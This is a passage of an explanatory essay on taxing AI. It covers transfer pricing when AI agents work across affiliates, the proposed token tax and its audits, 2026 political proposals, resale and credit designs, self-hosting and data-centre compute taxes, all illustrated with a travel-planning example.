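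Margins are harder to apply when agents pass a task back and forth between companies. Suppose the German company does 10 euros of work and charges the Polish company 10.50. The Polish company adds 20 euros of its own work and sends the result back. It charges 31.50 euros if it adds a 5 percent margin only to its own work, but 32.03 if it adds the margin to everything. The higher price includes a profit for the Polish company on the German company's work. The difference is small for one exchange, but over many exchanges it could shift a noticeable amount of profit without anyone having decided to. Charging a margin only on a company's own work prevents this, provided the logs separate that work from work that comes back.

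Cost plus a small margin suits document checks but fits a specialised agent less well. If the Polish agent uses weights fine-tuned on years of the group's data, and no outsider sells anything similar, the German company may be getting a service worth far more than 2 cents. The group then has to work out who developed those weights, again using the five functions in the OECD test.

Agents also make that test harder to use. A group could have agents do much of the research for its next model, run them from the Irish affiliate's account and claim that the development took place in Ireland. The account alone should not be enough, because the OECD looks for people who can make the decisions about risk and actually make them. But the test relies on important work needing many employees, whose location is hard to fake. The Irish affiliate would still need people qualified to direct the research,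 but twelve researchers directing thousands of agents might be enough, and moving them to Dublin is much easier than moving a laboratory.

### Users' locations in the five cases

Users' locations matter in a cost-sharing arrangement because each company's share of the costs depends on the benefits it expects from its territory. Facebook's arrangement had two territories, one covering the United States and Canada and the other the rest of the world, so whether a user was in France or Nigeria made no difference to the cost shares.

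The courts in these cases did not have to decide where customers consumed the product. In the Coca-Cola case, the IRS reallocated about $9 billion of income from seven foreign affiliates to the United States, although the people who drank the Coke were abroad. If the IRS won a similar case against the AI group with the French distributor, it might move 30 of the Irish company's 40 euros to the American parent, but France would still tax 3 euros.

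The stalled Amount A would have given France part of the group's profit because the group has customers there. Under transfer pricing rules, France would have to show that 3 euros is too little for what the distributor does. It could do this by proving that the French staff adapt the model or take real business risks. The number of people in France who use the model would not support its case.

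## Taxing tokens at the point of sale

France could collect more from the group with the French distributor by taxing each sale of inference instead of the profit. With a token tax, France would not have to decide what the distributor should earn, and the tax would apply even when the model's owner made a loss. But someone would have to count the tokens and assign each one to a country.

### The proposed surcharge and its audits

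*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax set as a percentage of the price that a provider bills for tokens. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company that sells 1 dollar of tokens would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them. The tax would apply only to companies above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

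An AI company could charge customers for all their tokens and report fewer to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the compute provider, the company that runs the computers, to check the count and report the tax. They propose three stages of audit, each for cases where the one before it fails:

1. The compute provider compares the reported count with its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
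2. The government charges a norm rate, based on average use for that type of model. If a company reports 800 tokens for a kind of request that normally takes 2,000, it pays tax on 2,000.
3. The AI company has to show outside auditors how it generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages don't work yet, which leaves only the most intrusive one. One difficulty is that the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways. A company might also bill for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one, or generate hidden reasoning that the auditor can't see.

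The surcharge depends less on these audits than the proposal suggests. If a customer pays 1 dollar, the tax is 10 cents whatever the token count, and a tax inspector can check the payment in the company's accounts. Token counts matter much more for a fixed tax per token.

No one at any of the three stages checks whether the buyer is a consumer or which country the buyer is in. In the travel chain, a data centre company in Norway would have to report tax owed to France on behalf of a traveller it knows nothing about.

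### Why economists would tax only final use

The exemption for businesses follows the advice of the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They expect AI to reduce the share of income that comes from work, and taxes on that income provide about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. A token tax can be a consumption tax if it applies only to final use.

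One argument against taxing the tokens that businesses use is production efficiency, a result Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose a French manufacturer can do a job for 10 euros with AI or for 10.50 with older software. A 10 percent token tax raises the cost of using AI to 11 euros, so the manufacturer chooses the software. The government collects no token tax, and the job uses 50 cents more in resources than necessary. A tax on the finished product would be the same with either method, so the manufacturer would still choose the cheaper one.

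Korinek and Lockwood also describe an opposing argument from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing income is costly, a government may accept some inefficiency to steer companies away from technology that replaces workers. Token taxes could serve that purpose, although steering stops working once human labour has lost most of its economic value.

Irwin and colleagues rely on both arguments, which lead to different conclusions. They introduce the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage of replacing an employee with a machine. But their surcharge would not apply to a company that replaces its call centre with an AI agent, because the company is a business customer. That leaves only the argument that governments need the revenue.

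### Political versions in 2026

Most politicians who have proposed token taxes want businesses to pay.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI companies' revenue | 3% |
| Tom Steyer, California | Data that large AI companies process for corporate users | "A fraction of a cent" per unit |
| OpenAI | Capital gains, corporate income, possibly automated labour | None given |
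| Greg Casar, US House of Representatives | The value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives more tax | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment |

Amodei raised the idea of taxing tokens in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*. *Tax the Bots*, by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, describes it as a 3 percent tax on revenue. By June 2026, Amodei was writing more generally about taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

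Tom Steyer planned to ask California's voters to approve a token tax that would pay for a state investment fund. A campaign spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", which is the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Steyer conceded the race for governor on 9 June (Mallon, 2026, *Billionare Tom Steyer ends California governor campaign*).

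OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper is less specific. According to Bloomberg Government, it suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income and says governments could explore taxes related to automated labour.

Representative Greg Casar introduced the most detailed of these plans, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, with two other Democrats on 6 August (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 percent of the value of the tokens or 3 percent of revenue from AI services, with each company paying whichever is higher. The tax would fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

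Casar told The New York Times that the second measure stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token, according to an extract on TaxProf Blog. At these rates, the token measure produces more tax only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's AI revenue, which could happen with a free chatbot. If the chatbot's tokens were worth $90 million and the company had $30 million in AI revenue, it would owe $1.8 million under the token measure instead of $900,000.

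For the travel chain, the revenue measure would raise more tax. The model company would owe 90 cents on its 30 euros. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill also covers companies that sell access to a large model, so the cloud reseller might owe another 1.20 euros on its 40 euros. Together they would pay 2.10 euros, partly on the same inference. PRIA's summary mentions no test of the user's location, so a request from Lyon would apparently be taxed the same as one from Texas.

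### The missing tax base

Irwin and colleagues write that providers bill tokens to a user in a particular jurisdiction, such as Greece or Argentina. This reasonably describes someone in Athens who buys credits directly from a model company. It fits a monthly chatbot subscription less well, because the subscriber isn't charged per token, though a government could tax the subscription price instead.

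A tax on tokens sold to final consumers collects nothing from the travel chain, although the model company charged 30 euros for inference. The model company and the reseller both meter tokens, but they sell only to businesses, so their sales are exempt. The orchestrator also sells to a business. The app company sells to a consumer, but it sells a planned trip for 100 euros rather than tokens.

The gap is large because most inference reaches people indirectly. If all of Anthropic's subscribers in 2025 had been private customers, a 10 percent surcharge on subscriptions would have raised about $79 million. The same rate on metered use, where most customers are presumably businesses, would have raised $380 million.

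Consumers would also pay different amounts of tax for similar services. A 20-euro subscription to a general chatbot would cost 2 euros more, while a travel planner or language tutor built on the same model would cost no more than before. AI companies would then have a reason to sell their chatbots as specialised products.

### Three repairs

Lawmakers could try to fill the gap with resale certificates, a tax on business use or credits for tax already paid. The table shows a 10 percent tax applied to the travel chain.

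| Version | Amount taxed (euros) | Tax (euros) | Country that collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to consumers only | 0 | 0 | None |
| Resale certificates that follow the tokens to the last sale | 40 | 4 | France |
| Tax on the business that uses the tokens | 40 | 4 | Ireland |
| Credits at every sale | 100 | 10 | France |

A buyer gives the seller a resale certificate to show that it will sell the product on, so the seller charges no tax. The cloud reseller could give one to the model company. The orchestrator would need a broader kind of certificate, because it uses the tokens to produce a travel plan instead of reselling them. If the law allowed that, the German app company would have to charge the traveller tax on the 40 euros' worth of inference in the plan. The app company would have to get this figure from the orchestrator, which charged the company 60 euros and probably doesn't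 want to reveal its costs.

If certificates covered only unchanged resale, the orchestrator would pay the tax, making it a tax on business use. This would be much easier to administer, because the reseller already has an Irish business as its customer and a record of what that business paid. It would also raise money from purchases on which VAT raises no net revenue. A French manufacturer that spent 1 million euros on a foreign model would pay 100,000 euros to France and could not deduct this from the VAT it owes.

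The disadvantage is that the tax goes to the buyer's country instead of the traveller's. If a French app company bought the 40 euros of inference directly, it would pay France 4 euros, but a German competitor selling the same plan to the same traveller would pay France nothing. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes exempting sales between businesses, partly because taxing them would make the tax build up along the chain and AI products less competitive.

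Credits like those in VAT bring the revenue to France only if the token tax also covers the orchestrator's and the app company's sales of travel planning. If those sales were untaxed and the orchestrator could still reclaim its 4 euros, the government would have to return everything it had collected. But taxing those sales makes the token tax a second VAT, and the traveller pays 30 euros of tax on the plan instead of 20.

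A second VAT would also need a definition of an AI product. It might cover a plan that a travel expert writes after asking a chatbot one question, or a printed guidebook with a few AI-written pages. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes defining "AI-ness" as a persistent problem for AI taxes. Raising the ordinary VAT rate would avoid this problem but also raise the tax on everything else. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, told Bloomberg Government that extending VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover would be better than a new tax on AI.

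### Foreign sellers, private copies and the size of a token

According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics of token taxes also argue that taxing American providers would subsidise foreign inference, because business customers could send their requests to providers abroad. This is a serious problem if a country taxes only its own sellers, but it matters less if the tax depends on the buyer's country, since foreign sellers can register for the tax or business buyers can report it themselves under a reverse charge, as with VAT.

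A revenue threshold partly reopens the gap, because a small foreign company below it can sell access to a similar model without paying the tax. A high threshold could also bring the same tariff threats as digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, because the United States would find a joint tax harder to block than a single country's.

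Companies could also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. There would then be no seller, token bill or outside compute provider to report the use. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips and research into hardware that can certify how a chip is used. But their surcharge exempts business users, so a company running a model for its own work would not owe it even if it bought the tokens. Self-hosting is a much bigger problem for taxes on business use.

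Casar's bill would tax some self-hosting. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An inspector would have to establish why the company installed the model. A firm that cut ten jobs and gave its remaining staff an AI assistant in the same year could say the two decisions were unrelated.

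Another objection is that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies by language. If a request comes to 20 tokens in English and 30 in Greek, a fixed tax per token would be 50 percent higher on the Greek version. A percentage tax would also be higher if the provider charged by the token, but only because the customer's bill was already higher.

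Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for each model family and separate norm rates for each language. They worry less about differences between models, since the tax would encourage companies to use fewer tokens. A company could also respond to a fixed tax per token by making each token longer. If it doubled both the length and the price of its tokens, customers would pay the same and the tax would halve.

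A fixed amount per token is also hard to set. Even a thousandth of a cent per token, a small version of Steyer's "fraction of a cent," comes to 10 dollars per million tokens. The travel question that used 5,000 tokens and cost 1.8 cents would be taxed 5 cents. The problem would grow as prices fell, since a tax equal to 10 percent of the price would equal 100 percent after the price dropped by nine-tenths. A percentage tax adjusts automatically, but it raises less money as prices fall unless use grows enough to make up the difference.

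Another criticism is that taxing a business input is less efficient than taxing profits. Casar replies that tax revenue from AI use would rise along with the unemployment AI causes, while corporate profits might not. That argument supports the tax as a reliable source of revenue but doesn't address its efficiency. In Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a tax specifically on AI would slow its adoption and probably do less than supporters hope. They favour changing how the United States taxes capital in general.

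### Taxes on computing and where the machines go

A tax on computing avoids the questions about users because it applies where the machines are. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill to charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Leddy reports that Salinas expects it to raise 1.76 billion dollars a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centre electricity use, and that utilities already measure what data centres consume.

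In the travel example, the Norwegian data centre company charges 8.80 euros for running the model. A 3 percent tax on its receipts would bring Norway 26 cents and France nothing. That split makes sense if the tax is meant to compensate people who live near data centres for higher electricity and water bills. It does little for countries that use AI but have few data centres, which Irwin and colleagues particularly want to help.

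Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They see a role for a compute tax only in a more distant future, when AI systems might use most of the economy's resources for their own purposes and leave too little human consumption to tax. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also opposes the tax and calls taxing AI services at the point of final consumption a more moderate option.

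Irwin and colleagues count a tax on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform, among the most serious alternatives to their own proposal, and they concede that it may be easier to audit. They object that if engineers halve the number of operations needed to write the same 1,000 tokens, the FLOP tax halves although the answer replaces just as much human work, while the token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed tax per token, but under their own 10 percent surcharge, the tax would also fall if the company passed the saving on to customers.

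Computing taxes also give companies a reason to run models elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may look for the country with the lowest tax. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute have similar concerns that such taxes could discourage data centres in the United States. India is already competing for data centres with its tax exemption for foreign cloud companies.

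How much inference would move depends on the tax. If electricity cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and made up a tenth of the cost of running a model, Salinas's tax would raise the total cost by less than 2 percent. A 10 percent tax on all computing would add 80 cents to the 8-euro cost of running the travel request. Companies can't easily move a finished data centre, but they can send requests to spare machines in another country within seconds, and they can build their next data centre there.

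A token tax based on the customer's country removes this incentive, because moving the machines from Norway to a low-tax country doesn't change where the customer is. The country that received the machines could still tax the data centre's modest profit. But if the token tax covers business use, the orchestrator could buy its inference through a subsidiary in a country without the tax, saving 4 euros on every trip while its staff stayed in Ireland. A government could respond by taxing the establishment that uses the tokens, as VAT does, but it would have to find out which office the agents work for.
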